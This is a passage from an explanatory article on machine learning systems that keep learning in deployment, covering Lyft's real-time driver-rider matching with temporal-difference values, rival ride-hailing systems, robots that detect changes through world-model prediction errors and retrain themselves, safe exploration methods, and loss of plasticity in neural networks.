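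Dong and colleagues tried this on two puzzle games whose rules the models had to discover: crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, and pushing a box to a target. Success rates rose from round to round. Within a round, adding lessons helped until they began to fill the working memory, and then the gains levelled off. Moving the lessons into the weights cleared that space and raised performance above what the notes alone had achieved. On the lake, the smallest model's responses shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round, because it no longer had to work out facts it had absorbed. The model also kept more of its unrelated abilities than it did under a version of the method that trained on off-policy data.

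The games give immediate, accurate feedback on every mistake, but customers don't. The model also has no correct answers against which to check the lessons it extracts, so false lessons can enter its weights along with true ones.

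## Lyft: matching drivers and riders in a market that the algorithm itself changes

Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, updates the estimates that guide its matching of drivers to riders every few seconds during service, whereas Cursor's engineers replace a fixed model every few hours. Lyft launched this system in late 2021, and *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first documented ride-hailing matcher that can learn in real time. The part that learns is a small component, a set of numbers estimating how much a driver can expect to earn from a given place and time. A conventional optimiser uses those numbers to assign drivers to riders.

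### When the nearest driver is the wrong one

The obvious rule, sending the nearest free driver to each rider as the request arrives, can increase total driving time. Azagirre and colleagues give an example in which Driver A is three minutes from Rider 1 and Driver B is two minutes away, so Driver B goes. A minute later, a request comes from Rider 2, who is five minutes from Driver B and ten from Driver A. Only Driver A is left, so the two pickups take 12 minutes of driving. Sending Driver A to Rider 1 and Driver B to Rider 2 would have taken eight.

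The losses compound when drivers are scarce. The nearest driver may be far away, and a driver on a long pickup cannot serve anyone else. If trips last 15 minutes, a driver with five-minute pickups completes three an hour, while one with 15-minute pickups completes two. Longer pickups leave fewer drivers free, which makes the next pickup even longer. Economists call this cycle the *wild goose chase*. Sébastien Martin, who worked on the Lyft system, compared it to "a death spiral for platforms" in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (2023).

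Lyft reduces the problem by matching in batches. Every few seconds, its software gathers the waiting riders and free drivers and weights each possible pair by how good the match would be. An optimiser then finds the set of pairs with the highest total weight, using each rider and driver at most once. A batch this short would still miss Rider 2, who appeared a minute later, but longer batches would keep riders waiting, and some might find another way to travel. Good weights also need some estimate of what will happen after the trip, because the trip moves the driver. A ride to an airport that is short of cars helps the next passengers there, while a ride to a quiet suburb may leave the driver with nothing to do.

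### Temporal-difference learning

Lyft's engineers treated each driver as an agent. If they had treated the whole platform as one agent, each action would have been a complete assignment of drivers to riders, and the number of possible assignments is enormous. The state is the driver's location, the time, and local supply and demand. The action is either to serve a trip, with the fare as the reward, or to stay idle, with a reward of zero. All drivers share one value function, V(s), which is the average future earnings of a driver in state s. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am, and one earns $300 that day and the other earns $150, the value of that state is $225.

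Waiting for drivers to finish work before averaging their earnings would be slow. *Temporal-difference learning* updates the estimate after a single trip, using the current estimate for the destination in place of the earnings still to come:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the fare, s′ is the driver's state at the destination, d is the length of the trip, γ is the discount factor and α is the step size. The rule has the same form as the running average for the bridge and the tunnel, but it replaces the reward with the fare plus the discounted value of the destination. This sum is the *target*, and the difference between the target and the old estimate is the *temporal-difference error*.

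In a hypothetical example, a zone has an estimated value of 12. A driver there takes a trip with a fare of 10 to a zone with a value of 8, and the discount for a trip of that length is 0.9. The target is 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2, so the error is 17.2 − 12 = 5.2. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the first zone rises by 0.52, to 12.52.

The software also learns from idle drivers. It treats each four-second wait as a very short trip with no fare, which slightly lowers the estimated value of the zone. If the discount is 0.9 for 20 minutes, one driver who waits that long in the zone lowers the zone's value from 12 to about 11.87.

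Changes in value also spread backwards along drivers' routes, from a trip's destination to the zone where it began. If the destination's value rises from 8 to 18, the next identical trip has a target of 26.2, and the starting zone gains value although its own fares have not changed. Errors spread the same way, because every target includes another estimate.

Many combinations of place and time have few trips, so a separate number for each would often be out of date. Lyft instead adds up factors that many states share, such as map squares, periods of the day and vehicle types, with nearby squares counting for more. A deep neural network could have represented finer patterns, but Azagirre and colleagues judged it too opaque for real-time use in such a critical part of the business.

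### From values to assignments

The weight of a match is how much more the driver can expect to earn by taking the trip, including the effect of ending up somewhere else. If nobody cancels, this equals the temporal-difference error, so the invented trip has a weight of 5.2. Suppose a second rider offers the same driver a fare of 8 for an equally long trip to a zone worth 14. That match has a weight of 8 + 0.9 × 14 − 12 = 8.6, so it beats the first trip despite the lower fare.

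The weight also depends on where the driver starts. If another driver could collect the first rider from a zone worth only 6, that match would have a weight of 11.2, because a driver leaving a quiet zone gives up less valuable opportunities. When a trip may be cancelled, the formula uses the expected fare and scales down the gain or loss from the move, since a cancelled trip doesn't take the driver to the destination.

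This division of labour limits what the learner can do. A bad value estimate can produce a poor match, but it cannot assign two drivers to one rider. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same arrangement at the Chinese company DiDi, where reinforcement learning estimates the later consequences of a match and the optimiser that the platform already trusted still makes the decision. Even accurate estimates disadvantage some riders. A passenger going to a low-value area gets a lower weight than one paying the same fare to go to a busy area, so when drivers are scarce the first passenger is more likely to wait.

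### Concerts, storms and the algorithm's own traffic

Lyft began the project in early 2020, when the pandemic sharply cut demand for rides. Drivers then left, and riders and drivers returned at different speeds in different cities. Earlier ride-hailing systems with learned values, including DiDi's, trained those values on historical data and kept them fixed for a period such as a week. Lyft's engineers wanted values that would adjust during a shock.

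In Miami, for example, the values in the week of New Year's Eve started close to those of the previous week, rose above them on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were few, and came back close to them in the last two days of the week. Nobody had to program the holiday into the system. A concert or a storm could affect the values in the same way, by increasing requests and fares and leaving fewer drivers idle.

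The updates also respond to the system's own effect on the market, which Behdin and colleagues consider the main source of change in this case. If the matcher sends too many drivers downtown, some sit idle, the value assigned to downtown falls, and later trips there get less weight. But the matcher adds up the weights in a batch, so if 50 drivers take trips to a district that needs ten, each trip counts the district's full value. That value falls only after the surplus drivers have begun to wait.

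Live learning can't anticipate a one-off event, because the values start to rise only when the requests come in. A planner could use a concert calendar to predict when the crowd will leave. Even after the values rise, the matcher can send a driver towards the stadium only if some rider wants to go that way. In Lyft's tests, most measures of the market took two to three hours to settle after the new policy started, so a surge lasting an hour could be over before the drivers were in position.

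A Lyft driver can receive the next rider before dropping off the current one, or swap riders on the way to a pickup. An early version of the system left out some of these complications and recommended poor matches in a nontrivial number of cases. Engineers had to improve the model themselves, because updating the values more often doesn't add missing features.

A system that updates quickly can also be misled by fares, because promotions and surge pricing change them for reasons that may soon disappear. DiDi's engineers therefore replaced raw prices with a rolling average in their own live learner (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*). The learned values started from zero and were unreliable early in the day. In one city, the tuned system gave them 57% of the weight at the start of the day and 99% by the end, with the rest on the immediate fare.

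### Two groups of riders, one set of drivers

An A/B test like Cursor's assumes that the version one user gets doesn't affect another user's result. Real World Data Science's *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that ride-hailing breaks this assumption because each assignment changes where drivers will be later, which affects other riders. Statisticians call such effects between test groups *interference*.

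Interference can make a useless algorithm appear to improve service. Suppose 100 riders, 50 in each group, compete for 80 drivers, and the new algorithm does nothing except claim drivers first. It serves all 50 of its riders and leaves 30 drivers for the other 50. The test shows 100% of riders served under the new algorithm and 60% under the old one, but if Lyft gave the new algorithm to everyone, it would still serve 80 riders out of 100. Interference can also make the test understate an improvement. If the new algorithm spreads drivers better across the city, riders in the old group benefit too, so the difference between the groups shrinks.

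Lyft used a *switchback experiment*, in which everyone in a region gets the same algorithm at any one time and the algorithm changes between time windows. In the simplified design that Azagirre and colleagues present, the experimenters divide the time into pairs of hours. For each pair, they randomly choose whether to run the old or the new algorithm in the first hour, then run the other in the second. They randomise each region separately and reverse every assignment in the second week, so that each algorithm gets the same hours of the week.

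Riders no longer compete across groups, but one window can now affect the next, because drivers whom the new algorithm has positioned well are still there when the old one takes over. In another invented example, the new algorithm eventually adds ten rides an hour. The gain builds evenly over two hours as drivers move, and fades evenly over two hours after a switch back. With alternating one-hour windows, the gain climbs from zero to five rides an hour under the new algorithm and falls back to zero under the old one. It averages 2.5 under both, so the experiment measures no effect. Four-hour windows give averages of 7.5 and 2.5, a difference of five, which is half the true effect. Discarding the first two hours of each four-hour window recovers the full ten but leaves only half the data.

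Lyft likewise discarded data from just before and just after each switch. Because its measures took two to three hours to settle, it needed windows of more than four hours, unusually long for the company. A week contains 168 one-hour windows but only 42 four-hour ones, so each test had to run longer to produce a reliable result. Even long windows miss slow effects. If riders use Lyft more next month because they found a car this month, demand rises under both algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show the effect.

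### What Lyft gained

The main experiment ran for a month in 2021 across all of Lyft's cities, with large, dense regions grouped separately from smaller, sparser ones. Requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate from these results gains of more than $30 million a year in revenue and millions of rides. Lyft handles hundreds of millions of trips a year, so the increase in rides is probably around 1%.

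Behdin and colleagues add better pickup times and driver utilisation to the list. Azagirre and colleagues report shorter waits and better driver availability, but their results table has no figures for pickup times or utilisation. Martin told Kellogg Insight that the improvement came from making better use of drivers, since the number of people using Lyft had not grown.

These results are good evidence that the new matcher beat the old one, but much weaker evidence that learning during deployment helped. Unlike the old matcher, the new one estimated the value of where a trip would leave the driver, and it updated that estimate live. Lyft switched both features on and off together in the experiment. To measure the benefit of live updates, it would have needed a third version with the same value function, frozen or retrained once a week. Behdin and colleagues use the case to support continual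 learning and credit the gains to online adaptation, which the experiment does not establish.

### Trust inside the company

Azagirre and colleagues write that online reinforcement learning remains rare in critical operations partly because "it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself". At Lyft, this difficulty extended to other teams. Martin gave the example of a pricing team that wants everything else to stay constant while it runs an experiment. If the matcher adapts to the new prices during the test, the team can't easily isolate the effect of the prices. He also worried that engineers who lose track of what the system is doing will have a harder time improving it.

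Using a simple value function helped somewhat, because engineers could plot the values on a map and see whether they made sense. In San Francisco, values were high only downtown at night, but over a much wider area on a weekday morning, as commuting would suggest. Such a map makes gross errors easy to spot, but it doesn't explain why a particular rider waited.

### Rivals that update less often

Soon after Lyft's launch, DiDi reported a matching system that also learned while in use. It matched drivers and riders every two seconds and updated the values every ten. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tested it for two weeks in five cities, alternating with a short-sighted standard method every three hours, before it went into full use in one major city in late December 2021. Driver income rose by 1.3% on average, weighted by the number of calls. It rose by nearly 2% in the largest test city but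 fell by 0.7% in one of the two smallest, and both of the smallest cities completed a smaller share of requests. The researchers suspected that the short-sighted method is already efficient where drivers and riders are sparse. If DiDi's markets settle as slowly as Lyft's, the three-hour windows would also have blurred the difference between the methods.

Their simulations compared live learning with a neural network trained on past data and then frozen, a comparison missing from Lyft's experiment. In two of three cities, the live learner raised driver income more than the frozen network did (4.3% against 2.9%, and 4.2% against 3.1%). In the third, where cancellations were common, the frozen network did slightly better (1.5% against 1.4%). The simulations covered only three days per city, and the two methods differed in more than their update schedules. The results suggest that live learning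 has a modest advantage in some markets but not all.

Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a neural network that learns driver values by the same temporal-difference principle, but it learns from stored trips and is retrained weekly. Uber considered live learning difficult because its decisions move real people, which makes stability a priority. Its engineers check the network's estimates against drivers' actual earnings, and when accuracy falls, the matcher automatically relies on the estimates less. In switchback experiments, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%, close to Lyft's 3%. The two companies started from different matchers, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that a value function can be useful without being updated every few seconds. Uber has since deployed the system in more than 400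 cities and is exploring real-time updates.

DiDi's newer work also keeps training away from live traffic. *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that decides whether to offer a driver a request now or hold it for a better match. The researchers first trained a reward model on pairs of related cases, one that ended in a completed trip and one that didn't. They then froze this model and used it to train the policy in a simulator. The feedback was often ambiguous, since a passenger may cancel because of a change of plans and a driver may miss a notification. The researchers therefore excluded cases in which the outcome was weak evidence of the match's quality. In an online test of a version trained without this filter, driver income fell by 0.37%.

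In a 28-day test in five Brazilian cities, the full version raised driver income by 0.64% and completed trips by 0.57% compared with a DiDi policy already in use. The test switched policies every 30 minutes, a far shorter interval than Lyft's. That may suit decisions about brief delays, but it leaves little time for any effect on drivers' positions to settle. DiDi now uses the new policy across its Brazilian market, with numbered versions, alarms and a way to roll back.

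*Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Lyft, deals with drivers who refuse trips. Lyft has traditionally offered each request to one driver at a time. A driver who ignores the offer is unavailable to other riders until it expires, after perhaps ten or twenty seconds, and the rider has to wait for another attempt. In simulations based on Lyft's data, offering a request to several drivers at once shortened the wait for a match and increased the number of completed matches. But it also makes more drivers unavailable to other riders, so somewhat cautious rules about whom to notify worked better in the long run. These rules use an adjustable threshold for the benefit of keeping a driver free, instead of a learned value for each zone. The simulations assume that drivers would accept offers as often as before, although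 drivers who have to compete for trips might well behave differently.

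## Robots that notice a change and retrain themselves

Cursor and Lyft can train continuously because their customers supply new data every minute. A robot has only its own body to practice with, and practice wears it out. One alternative is to keep the robot's policy fixed until something changes, and only then retrain it. The robot then has to detect the change itself. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that software agents often receive a message when they fail, whereas a humanoid robot has to infer failure from its own sensors.

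*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a system that detects a change and retrains itself, tested on two simulated robots and a real model car.

### Predicting the next 15 steps

The system relies on a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after a given action. If the policy steers a car left, the world model should predict that the car will turn and the left-hand wall will get closer.

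DreamerV3, the learning algorithm in this system, trains a world model and a policy together. An encoder compresses the current sensor readings into a short code, and a second set of numbers summarises what has happened so far. The model uses both, along with the chosen action, to predict the next code. Other parts of the network translate that code into sensor readings and a reward. The model can predict many steps ahead, without the robot moving, by feeding its own predictions back in. The policy trains mostly on these imagined sequences, so it needs far less real experience than a method that learns only from real actions.

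Engineers usually stop using the world model once training ends. Domberg and Schildbach keep it running. At every step it predicts the next 15 steps, and the software later compares the predictions with what happened. For each sensor variable x, the error at time t is

e = (1/15) × Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|, summed over i = 1 to 15

where x̂ is the prediction and x the actual reading. The average over all the variables is the *observation residual*. The same formula applied to the reward gives the *reward residual*. The software keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation of each, and it treats any value more than three standard deviations from the mean as a change. If the observation residual has averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a value of 0.56 starts the training.

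The two residuals compensate for each other's weaknesses. Unexpected observations don't show whether the change affects the task, and a drop in reward may come late. The method also assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the world model predicts badly, because both learned from the same experience.

The robot keeps operating during fine-tuning. The software retrains the world model on the robot's new experience and trains the policy inside the updated model. It leaves out all experience from before the change, because the robot may no longer work the way it did then, but this makes the robot more likely to forget old skills.

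Training should end when both residuals and three internal signals have settled. The first signal measures the model's error in predicting the next state, and the second measures its error in estimating future reward. The third measures how much better the policy's actions turn out than expected, which shows whether the policy is still improving. The system needs several signals because a policy can appear fully trained inside a world model that is still wrong.

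### A weak joint, a slow leg and a car in socks

The first test used Walker, a simulated two-dimensional stick figure. After 5,000 steps, the experimenters halved the gear ratio of one randomly chosen joint, and the figure began to fall. Across ten runs, most measures were returning to their old values within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. The figure still tripped occasionally and earned slightly less reward than before.

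The second robot was a simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged machine used in industry. The experimenters cut the top speed of the three motors in its right hind leg to a third. In nine runs, its gait became stable after an average of about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, and the slowest run finished training 17,000 steps after the damage. In another run, the signals never settled. The system correctly detected that the training was failing and eventually stopped it, but the robot still had no reliable gait.

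The real vehicle was a one-tenth-scale car, rewarded for forward speed and penalized for hitting the edge of the track. After 10 million steps in simulation, it drove jerkily on the real track and crashed. The observation residual jumped, and fine-tuning began. The driving became stable after about 10,000 steps (eight minutes), and the reward returned to the level it had reached in simulation after about 40,000 steps (a little over half an hour).

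The experimenters then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. It adapted within about 10,000 steps by driving more slowly.

These recoveries from changes that nobody had included in training are encouraging. But the paper does not report how many times the car test was repeated, and the new weights were not tested separately before they took effect. Cursor tests each checkpoint before release, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, also consider validation necessary before new weights reach a robot. Skipping it would also make official approval harder.

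The car had a reliable reward throughout, which many robots lack outside the laboratory. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) tried to retrain robots without one. Their world model learns to predict rewards in simulation. After a fault, they freeze that predictor and the encoder and update only the part that predicts how the state changes. They simulated a rover with a locked wheel, a spacecraft that had lost three of its 12 thrusters, and a robot arm with a screwdriver bent by 15 degrees.

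Over 60 minutes, the frozen policy failed at all three tasks. The reward-free learner recovered quickly at first but then became erratic and lost some of its gains, particularly on the spacecraft and the arm. Orsula and colleagues think the updates gradually changed the internal codes until the frozen reward predictor could no longer predict reward from them correctly.

### Choosing the threshold

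A trigger has to separate real changes from noise. At 20 readings a second, the car produces 72,000 an hour. If the residual followed a normal distribution, about 97 of those would exceed the mean by more than three standard deviations by chance. They would come in clusters, because neighbouring readings share most of their predictions, but each cluster could start needless training. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations would reduce these chance readings to about one every two days, but the car would have to perform much worse before it reacted.

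Short disturbances cause a similar problem. In the earlier *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), Domberg and Schildbach hit a 600-gram drone with a broomstick. The prediction error jumped, then returned to normal once the drone had regained its balance. An alarm was appropriate, but there was nothing lasting to learn. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) describes a controller that waits for a sustained loss of performance, then adds corrections to the policy's output without retraining the policy. Waiting keeps the controller from reacting to brief disturbances, but a robot with a broken leg may fall before the controller intervenes.

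An alarm based on a rolling average can miss slow changes. If wear raises the car's residual by 0.00001 per step and the software averages over the last 1,000 steps, the newest value is only about 0.005 above the rolling mean. That is a tenth of a standard deviation, so an alarm is hardly more likely than without wear. Yet after 100,000 steps, or 83 minutes, the residual has risen from 0.40 to 1.40. A fixed threshold would catch this drift, but it would also have to allow for any harmless changes that occur after the engineers set it.

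Averaging errors over sensors also hides changes. The socks barely changed the observation residual, although the error in the car's predicted rate of turn rose sharply. If a robot has 20 variables with an error of 0.1 each, and one of them rises to 0.5, the average rises only to 0.12. The drop in reward was a clearer sign, so a car without a reward signal might not have detected the socks.

In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) therefore monitor every channel separately as well as the average. Their monitor learns normal movement in simulation, and they set its thresholds from three one-minute runs on the real robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid. The monitor and a simple check for out-of-range readings together caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal ones. Three older methods each caught between 16 and 18 of the abnormal runs. Fifteen normal runs, none longer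 than ten minutes, are too few to show how often the monitor would interrupt a robot that works all day.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that anyone who sets a threshold is also guessing what the change will look like. Their method derives the threshold from the world model itself. Normally, a record of recent events helps the model predict the next observation. The software also makes predictions without that record, and it raises an alarm when the record no longer helps enough. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 1% in the tests.

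But when Zollicoffer and colleagues changed the damping in the joints of a simulated four-legged robot, the method scored 0.51 at detecting the change, where guessing scores 0.5. It also flagged things that had not changed. An agent that had always crossed a room from left to right treated the back of a door as new because it had never seen that side. Prediction error can be high because the world has changed or because the model never learned that part of it.

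### A broken sensor or a changed world

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes *sensory anomalies*, which change only what the agent observes, from *semantic anomalies*, which change how the world responds to its actions. A gyroscope that reports twice the true rate of turn is a sensory anomaly, and socks on a robot's wheels are a semantic one. Both can cause a large error in the same variable.

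Prediction error alone can't distinguish a real change from a faulty sensor, but its pattern gives some clues. In their earlier paper, Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by half in one simulation, and small errors appeared in many variables. When they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow, the largest error was in the elbow's own speed. The ball in the arm's hand also began to bounce, which the fingertip sensors registered. A faulty elbow sensor would not have changed the fingertip readings, at least until the controller reacted to the false reading. An independent instrument is a better check. If the gyroscope reports a spin but a laser scanner shows that the walls aren't moving, the gyroscope is probably wrong.

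Munn and colleagues used a language model to diagnose failures automatically. After an alarm, the model received a summary of which readings had departed from normal and when, and chose among 21 possible causes. It was right in 75% of 16 real failures, and when it also had a camera image, its top three choices always included the true cause. The cases they describe involved outside disturbances, loads, terrain and obstructions, so the test provides little evidence about diagnosing broken sensors. The diagnosis is meant to help an operator after a failure.

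The distinction matters most when the reward is calculated from the faulty sensor's readings. A policy can learn to work around a bad gyroscope if its reward is still accurate. But if the car's speed sensor sticks at a high value, the car earns full reward even when it isn't moving, so fine-tuning will teach it to stay still.

### Training one controller for many worlds

The model car crashed at first because of the *gap between simulation and reality*. Simulators get friction, weight and delays slightly wrong, and a policy can come to depend on those mistakes. Developers accept this because training on real machines is slow. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which would take months on a real machine.

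The main alternative to retraining is *domain randomisation*. Developers vary friction, weight, motor strength and other properties throughout simulated training, so that one fixed policy learns to cope with all of them. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation survived about as often in simulation as one trained with it, but on the real bicycle such policies vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

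Developers must still choose the range of variation. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges by how much a humanoid's forward speed differed from the commanded speed. The error was 0.35 metres per second with a narrow range, 0.20 with an intermediate one and 0.27 with a wide one. A policy that must handle a very wide range of conditions moves cautiously even in normal ones.

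Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, compared fixed and retrained controllers on a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kilograms. They tested it with a 15-kilogram load and on a slippery floor. The narrow training range included loads up to 3 kilograms, and the wide one went up to 20. A third controller was also fixed but inferred the conditions from its recent movements, a form of in-context adaptation. For the last two, the researchers collected about 30 minutes of data under the new conditions. They used it either to correct the load and friction values in the simulator or to update a learned world model, and then trained the policy there. The success rates in simulation were:

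| Controller | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, narrow range | 3% | 54% |
| Fixed, wide range | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, infers conditions from recent movement | 70% | 95% |
| Retrained in a corrected simulator | 96% | 0% |
| Retrained in an updated world model | 97% | 99% |

The wide-range policy stayed stable by walking on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure. The corrected simulator did badly on the slippery floor because the fitting procedure estimated the friction at 0.89 when it was 0.25. On the real robot, the narrow-range policy failed all five trials in each condition, while the policy retrained in the world model succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on oil. The inferring controller came within four points of the best result on the simulated slippery floor, but the researchers did not test it on the real robot. In simulation, retraining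 therefore has a clear advantage over a good fixed controller with the heavy load, but only a small one on the slippery floor.

This kind of retraining also depends on the data. When trained on data from a single policy, the world model predicted steady walking for a policy that collapsed immediately. Using data from many different policies largely fixed this. Sometimes useful data are impossible to get. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that the humanoid Digit fell whenever it tried to walk backwards, so there were no recordings of backward walking to use in correcting the simulator.

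Fixed controllers can also handle damage they were trained for. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) trained a separate part of the policy for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs. A second network identifies the condition from recent movement and selects the matching part. A real Unitree Go2 robot crossed rocky ground on three legs and, with both hind legs switched off, dragged itself across flat ground with its front legs. Changing parts of the policy is immediate and needs no practice on the damaged robot, but the network can only choose among these four conditions.

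*LocoFormer* (2025) takes a more general approach, training a controller on randomly generated robot bodies and giving it a memory that spans several attempts. The controller's weights stay fixed, but it can use its memory of a poor first attempt to do better on the next. It coped with added weight, motor failures and robots it had never controlled. However, the memory helps only if the new situation is similar enough to something in the controller's training.

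### Learning by falling over

A robot learning by trial and error usually fails more than once, and it can't undo a fall the way Cursor's users can reject a bad edit. Gao and colleagues note that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes how researchers usually hang humanoids from fixed frames when training them in the real world. The frames protect the robots but limit what they can practise.

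In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) counted failures while fine-tuning deliberately fragile policies for a Unitree Go2 robot. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights caused an average of 14.25 falls or crashes while the robot learned to trot and 69 while it learned to jump. They then added a *fallback controller*, a separate policy trained only to return the robot to a stable posture, which takes over when the body tilts too far. Failures fell to 7.5 for trotting and 17.5 for jumping, although the paper's text gives 27 for jumping.

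They reduced the failures further by limiting how much training could change. The original weights stay frozen, and training adds a correction to each layer, made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a layer with 256 × 256 weights, training adjusts 512 numbers instead of 65,536. With this restriction and the fallback, failures fell to zero for trotting and two for jumping. In an hour of practice on the real robot, the restricted method also improved the jump more than full fine-tuning did. Daneshmand and colleagues tested only flat ground and moderate disturbances, and they expect that stairs or debris may need a larger correction.

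### Dangers that someone has to list

*Constrained reinforcement learning* puts the danger into the training objective. Besides the reward, the agent receives a cost, such as 1 for every fall, and training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward, C the expected total cost and d the limit. A common method trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, and raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The limit applies to an average, so a limit of 0.01 falls per run still allows one fall in 100 runs. The agent may also exceed it during training, because it learns what causes falls partly by falling.

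A *shield* acts earlier, checking each action before the robot carries it out and blocking those that its rules classify as unsafe. Its predictions have to be right for the machine as it is now. Suppose a shield lets the model car drive at 3 metres per second as long as it can stop before the wall. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the car needs about 0.6 metres to stop. If socks reduce the coefficient to 0.3, it needs about 1.5 metres, and a shield that still assumes 0.8 will let the car get too close to the wall to stop. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) allows for some ignorance by giving the learner limited knowledge of its own dynamics and a "safe padding" around the danger it can perceive. At first, the padding may rule out manoeuvres that a fully trained agent would use.

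All these methods need someone to define the danger through a cost, a rule or a safe region. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), for example, the safety signal depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle, so an oily floor with no obstacles on it counts as safe. Daneshmand and colleagues tried to learn the safe region in simulation instead, but the boundaries often didn't match the real robot.

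One reply is that designers can list harms without foreseeing their causes. A robot can switch to its fallback when it tilts too far, whether oil, a heavy load or a dog has unbalanced it. This works well for falls, which look much the same whatever causes them. It doesn't help with harms missing from the list, such as a robot standing on someone's foot without tilting.

### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

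Another response is to make the robot cautious in unfamiliar situations. Dai and colleagues did this with their world model, in which several parts of the network separately predict the next state. Where the predictions disagree, the model probably lacks data. Training subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the reward, which steers the policy away from those situations. On the simulated slippery floor, a moderate penalty raised the success rate to 93.6%, from 77.6% without a penalty. A penalty ten times larger lowered it to 60.4% because the policy no longer explored enough to improve.

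In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues describe an agent that estimates how uncertain it is about the reward function and chooses a policy that is robust across the possible reward functions. It behaved cautiously in a series of test tasks without any safety information specific to them. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) proposes that agents first experience danger in simulators, where mistakes are harmless, and then use that experience to explore a new setting carefully. As the agent gains experience there, its predictions become more certain and it can gradually become less cautious.

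A cautious agent still has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, so the problem of the trigger returns. If socks hardly affect the average error, the agent has no reason to slow down. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) therefore gives an idealised agent a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, and has the agent take untested actions only when it is quite sure of their effects. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) goes further and argues that no agent can guarantee safety in fully general environments without outside guidance.

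A robot that calls for help still needs something safe to do while it waits. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a two-legged one that freezes mid-stride falls over, so Munn and colleagues pair their monitor with controlled falls and recovery movements as well as stops. Domberg and Schildbach add that the right amount of caution depends on where the robot is. An inspection robot with a damaged joint may need to relearn only enough to limp to a safe place and wait for a mechanic, while a rover stuck on another planet has to keep trying, even if the attempts put more strain on it.

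## Neural networks that lose the ability to learn

Each robot in Domberg and Schildbach's tests adapted to one or two changes, but a robot that works for ten years might face hundreds. Each round of retraining would start from the previous round's weights.

Two things can then go wrong. *Catastrophic forgetting* is when learning something new destroys an earlier ability. For example, the model car learns to drive in socks and then can't drive properly once they come off. *Loss of plasticity* is when the network gets worse at learning anything new, so the car adapts to the hundredth change far more slowly than to the first, or not at all. Preventing one failure can make the other worse. Freezing the weights stops all forgetting, but it also stops all learning. Replacing the network with a new, randomly initialized one makes learning easy again, but everything the old network had learned is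 lost.

### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Around the turn of the century, researchers had already seen neural networks lose plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) ran tests long enough to show how severe the loss could be.

They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and took its 1,000 categories in pairs. A network might first learn to tell cats from houses, and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The same network went on to the next pair, with only its output units reset. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

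On early pairs, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th pair, their accuracy was close to that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values. With some step sizes, their accuracy fell below the linear network's. Well-tuned networks usually improved over the first pairs before they declined, so a short test would have missed the decline.

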